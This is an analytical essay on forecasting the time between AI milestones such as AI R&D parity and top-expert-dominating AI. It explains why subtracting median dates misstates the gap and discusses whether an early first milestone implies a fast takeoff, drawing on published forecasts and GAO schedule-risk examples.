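# Forecasting the gap between two AI milestones when the first date and the gap are correlated

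## The two milestones and the gap between them

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) usually give dates for milestones. A milestone is a level of capability, such as the ability to replace a company's programmers, defined precisely enough that people could in principle agree on when it was reached. Many forecasters publish dates for several milestones. Each date is usually a median, meaning that the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive before that date as after it. Readers who want to know how long the gap between two milestones will be subtract one median from the other.

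One such pair is AI R&D parity, roughly the point at which AIs contribute more to AI research and development (R&D) than all the human researchers do, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives the start of 2031 as the median for parity and the start of 2034 as the median for TED-AI, and parity then arrives early, in the middle of 2028. A reader who keeps the second date would expect TED-AI five and a half years after parity, while one who keeps the three years between the medians would expect it in the middle of 2031. We can't tell from the two medians which reader is closer to right, or whether both expect far too long a wait, because that depends on whether the forecaster thinks an early parity tends to be followed by a short wait.

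The gap matters because it is the time people have to react after AI research is automated and before far stronger systems arrive. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if people knew they had six, twelve or eighteen months before radical superintelligence, they might be able to use that time to coordinate and to move AI labour from capabilities research to protective work.

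### A, B and G

Let A be the time from the forecast date to the earlier milestone, B the time to the later one, and G = B − A the gap. In the case above, the median of A is five years and the median of B is eight, so the *difference of medians* is three years. The earlier milestone then arrived after two and a half years. G is still unknown, and the quantity of interest is the *conditional gap*, which is the distribution of G given some fact about A, such as that A was two and a half years.

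A toy forecast with two equally likely futures shows how that works. In the fast future, A takes 2 years and G takes half a year. In the slow future, A takes 8 years and G takes 4.

The mean, or expected value, is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. A has a mean of 5 years, G a mean of 2.25 and B a mean of 7.25. The mean of G equals the mean of B minus the mean of A (7.25 − 5 = 2.25), however A and G are related. Before either milestone arrives, the expected gap is therefore 2.25 years. If the first milestone arrives at year 2, that rules out the slow world, and the expected gap drops to half a year. It drops because the date reveals which world this is, even though the forecaster's view of each world hasn't changed.

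It could do so because the forecast pairs each value of A with a value of G. A *joint distribution* makes such pairings explicit by assigning a probability to every combination of first date and gap. The table compares the two-world forecast with one in which A and G are independent.

| A (years) | G (years) | Probability in the two-world forecast | Probability if A and G are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
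| 2 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Both forecasts have the same odds for A alone and for G alone, and the mean of B is 7.25 years in both, so a reader who has only the means cannot tell them apart. But if A arrives at year 2, the expected gap is 2.25 years under independence and 0.5 years in the two-world forecast.

The two columns differ in their *gap correlation*, the correlation between A and G, which is 1 in the two-world forecast and 0 under independence. People easily confuse it with the correlation between A and B, which is much less useful. B is A plus G, so a late first milestone delays the second even if the gap does not depend on A. In the independent column, A and B have a correlation of about 0.86 even though the gap correlation is zero. A forecaster who says the two dates "are correlated" may therefore not be making any claim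 about the gap.

With even odds, any value between 2 and 8 years splits the probability of A in half, so the median is easier to explain if the fast world has a probability of 60%. The median of A is then 2 years and its mean is 4.4 years. The 90th percentile is the value that A has a 90% chance of not exceeding, here 8 years, and the median is the 50th percentile. Statisticians call a distribution with a long tail of late outcomes, like this one, right-skewed. The tail typically pulls the mean above the median.

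Real AI forecasts have a much longer tail on the late side than on the early side. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, forecast when coding would be automated. His median was mid-2032. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, five years earlier, and his 90th percentile was 2085, more than fifty years later.

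Durations like these vary by multiples, so their logarithms are often easier to work with. The *log spread* of a duration is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. With a log spread of 1, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the duration by about 2.7. In the two-world forecast at even odds, A has a log spread of 0.69 (a factor of 2 either side of 4 years) and G has a log spread of 1.04 (a factor of 2.8 either side of 1.4 years).

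### Parity and full automation

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines six AI milestones by how far a sector's output would fall if all the humans were removed from it. Farming output would fall by 100%, since tractors and combine harvesters do not drive themselves. A sector reaches *adequacy* when the loss first drops below 100%, so that machines can produce at least something by themselves. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the humans, and *supremacy* when removing the humans would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner can only make a computer play worse. Cotra applies all three levels to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI systems.

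Parity is a weaker condition than it sounds, because it requires only that losing the humans would hurt less than losing the AIs. When it arrives, humans may still do many important subtasks better than AIs, and losing them would still hurt.

Removing the AIs could mean going back to last year's models or to none. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines AI R&D parity as the point at which the leading AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers and programmers than to go back to 2020-era AI. He counts everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research among those fired.

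*Full automation of AI R&D* is a stricter milestone, at which firing all the humans would barely slow progress. Greenblatt defines "barely" as a slowdown of about 5%. Cotra had earlier used 25%, called that threshold arbitrary, and described systems that meet it as somewhat better than parity.

### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project divides the same stretch of progress differently, by the kind of worker that AI replaces. Its *Automated Coder* (AC) can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a test of the same form as parity, which is whether the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog objected that no company faces this choice, so people could disagree about whether AC had arrived and no event would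 settle it. The objection also applies to Greenblatt's parity, so "A happened in mid-2028" will be an estimate, and probably a disputed one.

The *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) makes even the best human AI researchers obsolete. Besides coding ability, this requires what the group calls research taste, which is the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

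Earlier definitions of both milestones were stricter. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a "superhuman coder", an AI system that the company could run as 30 times as many agents as it had human researchers, using 5% of its computing budget, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. Their definition of SAR included the same requirements for speed and number of agents. The later definitions drop the thirtyfold requirements, so forecasts made in 2025 for the superhuman coder and in 2026 for AC are forecasts of different events.

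The AI Futures Project took the TED-AI milestone from Greenblatt, who coined the term in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*. He defined TED-AIs as AIs that beat top human experts at virtually all tasks a person can do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. He later explained that he excludes narrow experience specific to one job, such as an engineer's knowledge of a particular plant. Under the AI Futures Project's more concrete test, a TED-AI dropped into the present with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. Greenblatt worries that this test is a bit weaker than the group intended, and adds that the AI should also beat human experts in any reasonably important field of R&D when the work is remote.

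He expects SAR to come before TED-AI, because an AI can take over AI research while still lagging humans at something like vision. The last milestone is *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), which is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines "far better" as a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

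### Why definitions move dates by years

Cotra warns on Planned Obsolescence that when someone's timelines are only a few years long, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median. The last parts of a job may be much harder to automate than the first, and a stricter definition includes them. The effect can be much larger over longer horizons. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations, though some of that gap reflects how the surveyors framed the questions. Other changes of threshold make little difference. Greenblatt gave parity a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and full automation about 26%.

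Even a fixed definition has to be translated into something measurable. The AI Futures Project long used "time horizons" for AC, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, lowered his estimate of the time horizon AC would require from three years to one year, which was one reason he moved his median forecast for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028.

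The gap G depends on how both milestones are defined. A looser definition of the earlier milestone makes A earlier and lengthens G by the same amount, because B doesn't change. A stricter definition of the later milestone lengthens G without changing A. Someone who takes A from Greenblatt and B from the AI Futures Project is therefore measuring a gap that neither of them forecast.

The assumptions behind the dates have to match as well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's forecasts since August 2026 assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Greenblatt's dates include ordinary regulatory obstacles but mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down. A deliberate slowdown that began after parity would lengthen G without changing A.

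Disagreements over what counts as SAR matter more when the two milestones are closer together. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, the gap could be only a few months, and using a different definition of SAR could shift its date by that much.

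### Skew and correlation

Two separate claims imply that a reader who subtracts medians will expect too long a gap.

When A and G both have long right tails, the difference of medians usually exceeds the median of G. This can happen even when A and G are uncorrelated. For example, if the gap in the toy forecast at 60/40 odds is instead half a year with probability 60% and 4 years with probability 40%, regardless of A, then the median of A is 2 years and the median of B is 6. The difference of medians is 4 years, while the median gap is half a year.

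The other concerns correlation. If the gap correlation is positive, an early A makes the expected gap even shorter, as in the example where A's arrival at year 2 cut the expected gap from 2.25 years to 0.5. Forecasters usually express this by saying that shorter timelines go with faster *takeoff*, where takeoff is the period of AI progress after AIs have taken over most AI research.

Greenblatt makes both claims in the Redwood Research post, where his median dates for parity and TED-AI are around 3.5 years apart, but his median gap, given parity before 2035, is maybe 1.75 years. Anyone can check the effect of skew by arithmetic once a forecaster has written down the distributions, but a positive gap correlation is a belief about how AI progress works. Kokotajlo has doubted it, reasoning at the end of 2025 that if the first milestone comes late, so much computing power will have accumulated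 that takeoff might be extremely fast.

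## Why subtracting one median from another usually overstates the gap

The difference between Greenblatt's median dates for parity and TED-AI is about twice the median gap he gives. These figures are consistent because subtracting one median date from the other doesn't necessarily give the median gap, although subtracting mean dates does give the mean gap.

The mean of B minus the mean of A is exactly the mean of G. A mean is a sum over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, and adding up the Bs gives the same total as adding up the As and the Gs. Medians don't generally subtract this way, because a median is the value in the middle future once the futures are ranked. Ranking them by A, by G and by B can give three different orders, and the future in the middle of one may be near the end of another.

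### Two exponential waits

The error is easy to calculate for exponential waits. A wait is exponential if its chance of ending in the next month stays the same however long it has already lasted. Suppose A and G are independent and exponential, each with a mean of one year. Each has a median of 0.69 years (the natural logarithm of 2). The probability that B has arrived by time t is 1 − (1 + t)e^(−t), which reaches one half at t = 1.68, so B's median is 1.68 years. Subtracting A's median from B's gives 0.99 years, which is 42% longer than the median gap of 0.69 years.

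In a quarter of cases, both waits are shorter than their medians, and B arrives within 1.39 years, the sum of the two medians. In another quarter, both are longer, and B arrives after 1.39 years. In the remaining half, one wait is shorter than its median and the other is longer. The shorter wait can be at most 0.69 years below its median, since no wait is less than zero, but the longer one can exceed its median by any amount. In 69% of these mixed cases, the excess is larger than the shortfall, so B arrives after 1.39 years. Overall, B has only a 40% chance of arriving within 1.39 years, so its median is later than that.

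Greenblatt gives a similar reason in the Redwood Research post. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances compound when one delay follows another.

### An exception

This is only a tendency for right-skewed distributions, although Greenblatt states it as a rule. Suppose A and G are independent, and each is zero with probability 49%, one year with probability 49% and 100 years with probability 2%. Each is heavily right-skewed, with a median of one year and a mean of 2.49 years. Their sum, B, is zero with probability 24% and one year with probability 48%, so its median is also one year. Subtracting A's median from B's therefore gives zero, although the median gap is one year.

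The 100-year tail is too rare to move the median of the sum. Nearer the middle, the shape of the distribution has the opposite effect from the exponential case. Waits below the median are a full year below it, and nearly all other waits equal the median, so a longer wait rarely makes up for a short one. The rule would still fail if each value were spread over a few weeks to make the distribution continuous.

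The same assumption appears in traffic research. *Optimal estimates for short horizon travel time prediction in urban areas* (2015) gives an example where three median travel times of 5, 7 and 8 sum to 20, while the median of the total is 24. It then assumes that for independent, identically distributed and positively skewed times, the sum of the medians never exceeds the median of the sum. The waits of 0, 1 and 100 years meet all those conditions but violate the inequality.

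A forecast of G has this shape if the forecaster thinks TED-AI will either follow parity almost at once or take another year, with a small chance of a very long stall. A single peak followed by a smooth tail is more common, and for that shape the difference of medians is generally too long if A and G are independent.

### When A and G always rise together

Now suppose that a future with a later A never has a shorter G, so the mixed cases, with one wait short and the other long, never occur. Statisticians call such quantities *comonotonic*. Ranking the futures by A, by G or by B then gives the same order, so the same future is in the middle of all three rankings.

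Percentiles add in this case. *An overview of comonotonicity and its applications in finance and insurance* (Deelstra, Dhaene and Vanmaele, 2009) states that any percentile of a comonotonic sum equals the sum of the same percentiles of its parts. For proofs, it cites *The concept of comonotonicity in actuarial science and finance* (Dhaene, Denuit and colleagues, 2002). The median of B is therefore the median of A plus the median of G, so the difference between the medians of B and A is exactly the median gap.

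The two-world forecast at 60/40 odds is comonotonic, since the fast world has both the earlier A and the shorter G. Subtracting the median of A (2 years) from the median of B (2.5 years) gives the correct median gap of half a year. When A and G had the same odds but were independent, subtracting gave 4 years.

### A lognormal forecast

The error shrinks gradually between independence and this limit. Suppose A has a median of 4 years, G has a median of 2, and both are *lognormal*, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed, with log spreads of 1. There is then an 80% chance that A falls between 1.1 and 14.4 years, and the same chance that G falls between 0.6 and 7.2. If the logarithms are also jointly normal, a single number, the gap correlation between them, determines how A and G are related.

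| Gap correlation (logarithms) | Chance that one wait is short and the other long | Median of B (years) | Difference of medians (years) | Median gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 67% | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 0 | 50% | 7.2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 0% | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The median gap is 2 years in every row because the correlation doesn't change the distribution of G on its own. The difference of medians is 60% too long at zero correlation, 30% too long at 0.5 and exactly right at 1. The error shrinks because a higher correlation leaves fewer of the mixed cases that push up the median of B, as the second column shows.

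A positive correlation between A's date and the gap reduces how much the difference of medians overstates the gap. This is easy to get backwards, because forecasters who believe that shorter timelines go with faster takeoff also tend to say that the gap will be shorter than their medians suggest. The correlation does shorten the gap they should expect conditional on an early A. But before A arrives, a forecaster who believes in a strong correlation has less reason to shorten the difference of medians than one who believes in none.

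The mean of B is 9.9 years in every row, even as its median falls from 7.6 to 6.0. Deelstra and colleagues explain that, for parts with fixed distributions, the sum is most spread out when the parts are comonotonic, because a high value of one part then never offsets a low value of another. Here, a stronger correlation makes very early and very late dates for B more likely, and the long tail of late dates keeps the mean from falling as the median moves earlier.

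Subtracting the medians gives roughly the mean gap when G is independent of A and A is much more uncertain than G, because adding G then shifts the middle of a broad distribution by about the average of G. At zero correlation, the difference of medians is 3.2 years and the mean gap is 3.3 years. In the exponential example, the difference was 0.99 and the mean was 1. This agreement depends on independence. At a correlation of 0.5, the difference of medians is 2.6 years, well above the median gap and well below the mean.

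Subtracting other percentiles causes a different error. When A and G are independent, it makes the range of likely gaps too narrow. In this forecast, the gap has an 80% chance of lasting between 0.6 and 7.2 years. Subtracting the 10th percentile of A from the 10th percentile of B gives about 1.6 years, and the same subtraction at the 90th percentile gives about 5.2. A reader who took those two figures as the 80% range would put the chance of a gap shorter than 1.6 years at 10%, when it is about 41%. That is a serious mistake for anyone deciding how much to prepare before parity arrives.

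### Schedules and budgets

Project managers face the same arithmetic when they add up the times or costs of separate tasks. The US Government Accountability Office's *Allocating, Phasing, and Converting a Risk Adjusted Cost Estimate* describes the general pattern for budgets, in which the 80th percentiles of the parts sum to more than the 80th percentile of the total, and the 20th percentiles sum to less than the total's 20th. Likewise, adding the median times of tasks done in sequence does not generally give the median finish time.

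GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* includes an example schedule for building a house. Each task has a minimum, a most likely and a maximum duration, such as 3, 4 and 6 days for hanging the drywall. With a single duration for each task, the schedule ends on 10 February. GAO then simulated the schedule thousands of times, drawing a random duration for every task each time. The expected finish was 25 February, and the chance of finishing by 10 February was about 7%.

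Not all of those fifteen days come from adding up typical task times. The most likely duration is the peak of a distribution, and when the distribution is skewed to the right, the peak is below the median. If the drywall's duration follows a triangular distribution, as GAO assumes, its median is about 4.3 days. Some house-building tasks also run in parallel, and work that depends on two of them must wait for the slower one. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives an example in which two tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, and the milestone that depends on both has only a 36% chance. G begins when A ends, so the two don't merge in this way, but a milestone that needs several separate capabilities could be late for this reason.

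Costs have no parallel paths, so it is easier to see how much of the error comes from adding medians. In GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, the most likely costs of a drone's parts add up to $2.47 billion for 32 aircraft. The simulated median of the total is $2.61 billion, and the programme has about a 15% chance of costing $2.47 billion or less. The parts' medians, which can be calculated from the ranges GAO prints, also add up to about $2.61 billion, so nearly all of the shortfall came from using most likely costs instead of medians.

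Adding medians causes little error in GAO's budget because software accounts for most of the uncertainty, and the distributions of most other large costs are nearly symmetrical. Every cost also has a fixed maximum. AI forecasts have no such limit, and both A and G can be uncertain by large multiples, so the error can be far larger.

A simulation that combines the parts correctly doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because the result still depends on the distributions people put in. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a Department of Veterans Affairs medical centre in Las Vegas that was due for completion by 29 August 2011. GAO interviewed 14 experts, built 20 risks into a simulation and got a median date of 1 March 2012. The department accepted the building on 14 December 2011, between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the simulated dates. We can't tell from one project whether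 the simulation was too pessimistic or the builders were lucky, and GAO had assumed that managers would do nothing more to reduce the risks.

### The trouble with means

The difference between two mean dates equals the mean gap, so forecasters could avoid the problem by publishing means. But the mean of a long-tailed forecast depends heavily on its latest dates, which forecasters usually have the least evidence about.

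The forecasts for Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* from August 2026 illustrate this.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates for later milestones forward sharply in November, so these forecasts are no longer current, but their shape is what matters here. Lifland's median is a little over three years after the forecast date and his 90th percentile is 44 years after it. The AI Futures Project told a reader that one reason for such a long tail is that computing power and human labour grow more slowly further into the future.

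Kokotajlo's three dates fit a lognormal curve well, and its mean would be around the middle of 2028, some months after the median. If the later half of Lifland's forecast also follows a lognormal curve, through the median and the 90th percentile, its mean would be around 2050. The two means would then be more than twenty years apart, although the medians are about two years apart. Lifland's mean would also be at roughly the 84th percentile of the forecast, so Lifland would think AC very likely to arrive before its "expected" date. By comparison, GAO's *Cost Contingency* puts the mean of a typical right-skewed cost distribution between the 55th and 65th percentiles.

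Even the 2050 figure depends on a guess about what happens after 2070. Lifland gives a 10% chance to dates later than October 2070, so moving the average of those dates a decade later moves the mean a year later. Three percentiles don't even determine whether the mean is finite. *Risk aggregation and stochastic dominance for a class of heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) includes the log-logistic among several common distributions that can have an infinite mean. In one simple version of the log-logistic, the chance that a wait lasts longer than t years is m/(m + t), where m is the median. That version has an infinite mean even though its 90th percentile is only 9 times its median. Lifland's 90th percentile is about 13 times the median, measured from the forecast date.

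Any chance, even 1%, that a milestone never arrives also makes its mean infinite. A forecaster can exclude the futures in which that happens, but must then exclude the same futures for both milestones. Suppose the two-world forecast has a third, equally likely future in which A arrives after 14 years and B never does. The mean of A over all three futures is 8 years. The mean of B over the two in which it arrives is 7.25 years, so subtracting gives a gap of minus 0.75 years. Over the two futures in which both arrive, the mean of A is 5 years and the mean gap is 2.25 years, as before.

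## Whether an early first milestone goes with a short gap

Most forecasters who have written about the gap correlation think it is positive, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. An early A may be a sign that AI progress is easier than people thought, so the next stretch is probably easier too. The date may also matter in itself, because computing power for AI research will probably grow more slowly in the 2030s than it does now. But other causes lower the correlation.

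### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* makes the most detailed attempt to forecast A and G together. Its model simulates a leading AI company many times, with different assumptions each time. The main measure of capability is *effective compute*, the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency, so a better algorithm counts as extra chips. AC arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. In the December 2025 version, the modellers estimated that level by extrapolating time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

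Up to AC, the simulated company speeds up mainly by automating its coding. After that, more coding automation helps less and less, because the company can't run all the experiments it can code. Progress then depends mostly on research taste. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. This raises software efficiency, which produces AIs with better taste, but new ideas also get harder to find.

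In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that whether this loop speeds up by itself depends on two numbers. One is m, the number of doublings of research taste that AIs gain from each doubling of software efficiency. The other is β, the number of doublings of accumulated research needed to double software efficiency. If only taste is improving, the speed of research doubles once software efficiency has doubled 1/m times. By then, each further doubling of efficiency needs 2^(β/m) times as much research, but the research is going twice as fast. So each doubling of research speed takes b = 2^(β/m)/2 times as long as the one before. When m is larger than β, b is below 1 and the doublings keep getting shorter.

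With Lifland's median settings (β = 0.315 and m = 0.248), b is 1.2, compared with about 0.7 in the older model behind AI 2027. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take 3.2 years at 0.7 and 26 years at 1.2. The full model reaches ASI much sooner than the 26-year figure implies because compute also keeps growing, but the fastest takeoffs still depend on a low b.

In the model, b and the first date are positively correlated, which is evidence that the gap and the first date are too. In 17% of all simulations, b was at least as low as in the AI 2027 model, compared with 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Simulations with such fast doublings were therefore about 2.6 times as likely as the others to reach a superhuman coder that early, though most of the early simulations had slower doublings. If about a tenth of all simulations reached the milestone in 2027,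 and b and the date follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, the correlation between them is only about 0.3. The correlation between the date and the gap could be higher or lower, since b is only one of the things that determine the gap.

The modellers give two explanations for the pattern. The first is that some of the model's parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder. The second is that they made the parameters for how quickly coding ability improves correlated with those for how quickly research taste improves. That is a reasonable judgement, but the model assumes this correlation, so its results are not evidence for it. The two percentages don't show how much of the rise from 17% to 35% comes from this assumption.

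### Shared causes

A simpler model shows that a positive correlation can arise even when the input assumptions are drawn independently of each other. Thomas Kwa published the model in February 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In the model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and one parameter sets how stretched out the curve is.

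At the quick end of Kwa's range for that parameter, effective compute has to grow about 1,000-fold to take automation from 50% to 99%, and then another 32-fold to reach 99.9%. At the slow end, it has to grow about 240 million-fold to reach 99%, and then another 16,000-fold. Uncertainty about this parameter therefore makes a late 99% go with a long wait for 99.9%. Kwa found that this parameter and β delayed 99% automation the most, and β also applies both before and after that milestone. Because the model leaves out research taste, it doesn't cover takeoff and can't be used to estimate how strong the correlation is for a gap that ends at TED-AI or ASI.

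The same reasoning applies to obstacles that either exist or don't. In their April 2025 takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and argued that most barriers that could prevent SAR in 2027 would also have blocked the superhuman coder. Suppose there's a 50% chance that current methods learn too inefficiently for either milestone. If A has a 5% chance of coming early with that barrier and a 30% chance without it, an early A lowers the probability of the barrier from 50% to 14%.

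Kokotajlo and Lifland's median gap from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was about four months, and from superhuman coder to ASI about a year. Both medians assumed that the superhuman coder arrived early, so it is a mistake to apply them to one that arrives in 2035. Even for an early arrival, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from coder to researcher would be a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, in which case humans working alone would have needed between two and fifteen years to solve it.

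Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note on which scenarios people should prepare for, argues that if each improvement in AI is harder, more expensive or slower to get, both the first milestone and the takeoff take longer. It also gives a more specific reason, based on three ways AI can improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips and building more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these loops, and AI will probably automate it first. If the software loop is enough by itself, the first milestone comes early and the rest follows quickly. Otherwise, progress has to wait for factories.

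Cotra reaches a similar view in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. On the slow-takeoff view, AI's improvement of AI becomes explosive only once machines have also automated the physical side of making chips. Cotra adds that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect a later first milestone.

All of these arguments depend on A's date being evidence of how hard AI progress is. It is good evidence only if difficulty moved the date. If a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips and delayed A by four years, we would learn very little from the delay about how many steps separate AC from ASI.

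### A late start meets slower compute growth

Such a delay could still lengthen the gap, because it would push takeoff into a period when compute grows more slowly. Lifland told AXRP that growth in compute and human labour will slow a lot in the 2030s and beyond if AI hasn't reached top-expert level by then. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, doubles in 2030, and then grows by a smaller factor each year, down to 1.25 in 2058. On those figures, getting ten times as much compute takes about 2.4 years at today's rate and about 4.2 years at the 2040 rate.

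Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a reason to expect this in *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Larger build-outs take longer to plan and construct, and Epoch AI assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year of lead time. Companies can delay the slowdown for a year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training. This too is a projection, but it concerns construction, which people understand much better than research taste.

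The AI Futures Model includes slowing compute growth, and an exchange in the comments on the December post tested its effect. A reader changed the setting for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. ASI came 2.7 years after AC at a setting of 0.90, where doublings get easier quickly, and over 4 years after AC at 1.00, where they don't get easier at all. The setting is supposed to affect only the period before AC, so one of the modellers guessed that it changed the gap only by changing AC's date, and checked by delaying AC in several different ways.

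| Change to the settings | AC | ASI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings get easier very slowly (0.99) | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Time horizons currently double every 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| AC needs the longest time horizon allowed, and doublings get easier slowly (0.95) | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
| As in the row above, with time horizons currently doubling every 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

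The gaps are nearly identical, which seemed to confirm the guess. The modeller then added the correction that these settings also change how efficiently AIs do coding tasks when AC arrives, because a higher requirement for AC makes automation spread more gradually as effective compute grows. The modeller still thought that compute growth mattered more, but said that checking this would take more work.

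The test can't separate the two explanations. All the settings in the table delay AC in the same way, by raising the effective compute it needs, so they would produce matching gaps whichever explanation was right. A better test would be to hold compute growth at today's rate and check whether a late AC still led to a long gap.

### Compute that piles up

Some people argue instead that the gap correlation is negative, with a later A followed by a shorter gap, because a late A arrives in a world with far more chips. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discussed a "hardware overhang". If AI is held back by a missing idea, hardware keeps improving while people search for it, and once someone finds it they can run the new AI in enormous numbers or at great speed. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used this to argue that short timelines with a slow takeoff were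 the safest combination, saying that an early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang and so make a slow takeoff more likely.

For similar reasons, Kokotajlo doubted the positive correlation that the AI Futures Model produces. Besides the stock of compute, he pointed out that the first methods to reach the milestone will probably use compute inefficiently, so researchers could quickly make large gains by improving them. He offered this as something to think about further and didn't conclude that the correlation is negative.

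Kwa's simulations give the argument some support. When automation comes quickly, the number of AI coders grows faster than the supply of chips, so by 2030 each human or AI coder has much less compute for experiments than today. When automation takes until about 2035, each has about as much as now. A company that starts takeoff later would therefore be less held back by a shortage of experiments, which is one of the main things that slows takeoff in the AI Futures Model.

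Tom Davidson's takeoff model gives a way to estimate how much compute would have to accumulate before a late first milestone made the gap shorter. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess was that training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value.

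Kwa puts software efficiency growth at fivefold a year at the start of 2026, alongside the 2.6-fold growth in compute. At those rates, and ignoring any speed-up from AI itself, effective compute grows 10,000-fold in 3.6 years. At the slower compute growth assumed for 2040, it takes 4.3 years. But if the company could also put idle chips to work at once, it would get part of that increase immediately. With ten times as much compute available this way, the gap would be 3.2 years, shorter than with an early start. The idle compute offsets the slower growth when it is a bit over four times what the company was already using. The real figures would be different because AI would speed up the research, but whether a later start shortens or lengthens the gap would still depend on the amount of idle compute.

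Whether there is surplus compute depends on why A was late. If A needed more compute than people expected, the company used the extra chips to get there and has few to spare. If everyone was waiting for an idea, there could be a lot of spare compute. The AI Futures Model mostly represents the first case, since AC arrives when effective compute reaches the required level. AC is late in the model when it needs more effective compute, so it's no surprise that late ACs didn't lead to fast takeoffs, and they are poor evidence against Kokotajlo's doubt.

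I expect the missing-idea case to be less common than it looked in 2014, because AI companies now spend heavily on chips and use them as they arrive.

 

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats unused room for better software as the largest overhang and the one that takeoff uses up fastest. In that model, once investment has reached its ceiling, as it might on long timelines, having invested earlier doesn't change takeoff's top speed. On short timelines, investment can still rise, and raising it makes takeoff significantly faster. This counts against Altman's argument, because hurrying to use up the hardware overhang would itself speed up takeoff.

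### A low bar

Milestone A can also come early because its definition was easy to meet. Cotra observes in Planned Obsolescence that people who expect artificial general intelligence within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a mild version of it, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

Within a single forecast, uncertainty about what counts as reaching the first milestone makes the gap correlation more negative. Let T be the time until AI meets some fixed standard and H the time from then until B. If people declare the first milestone e years before AI meets that standard, then A = T − e and G = H + e. When T, H and e are independent, the covariance of A and G is minus the variance of e. If T has a standard deviation of five years and the other two have one year each, the gap correlation is about −0.14. If all three have a standard deviation of one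 year, it is −0.5. Uncertainty about the definition therefore matters more as the milestone gets close, because it makes up more of the remaining uncertainty about the date.

Uneven progress has a similar effect even when the definition is clear. Companies can check automatically whether code works, which makes coding easier to train than research taste. If AC comes early for that reason, the AIs that replace the programmers may still be poor at choosing experiments, and SAR could be far off. The AI Futures Model allows for this by treating research taste at AC as uncertain. But its setting for taste is tied to AC, so lowering the bar for AC makes that level of taste arrive earlier too. The model therefore leaves out much of the low-bar effect and probably overstates the gap correlation.

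### Reactions to the first milestone

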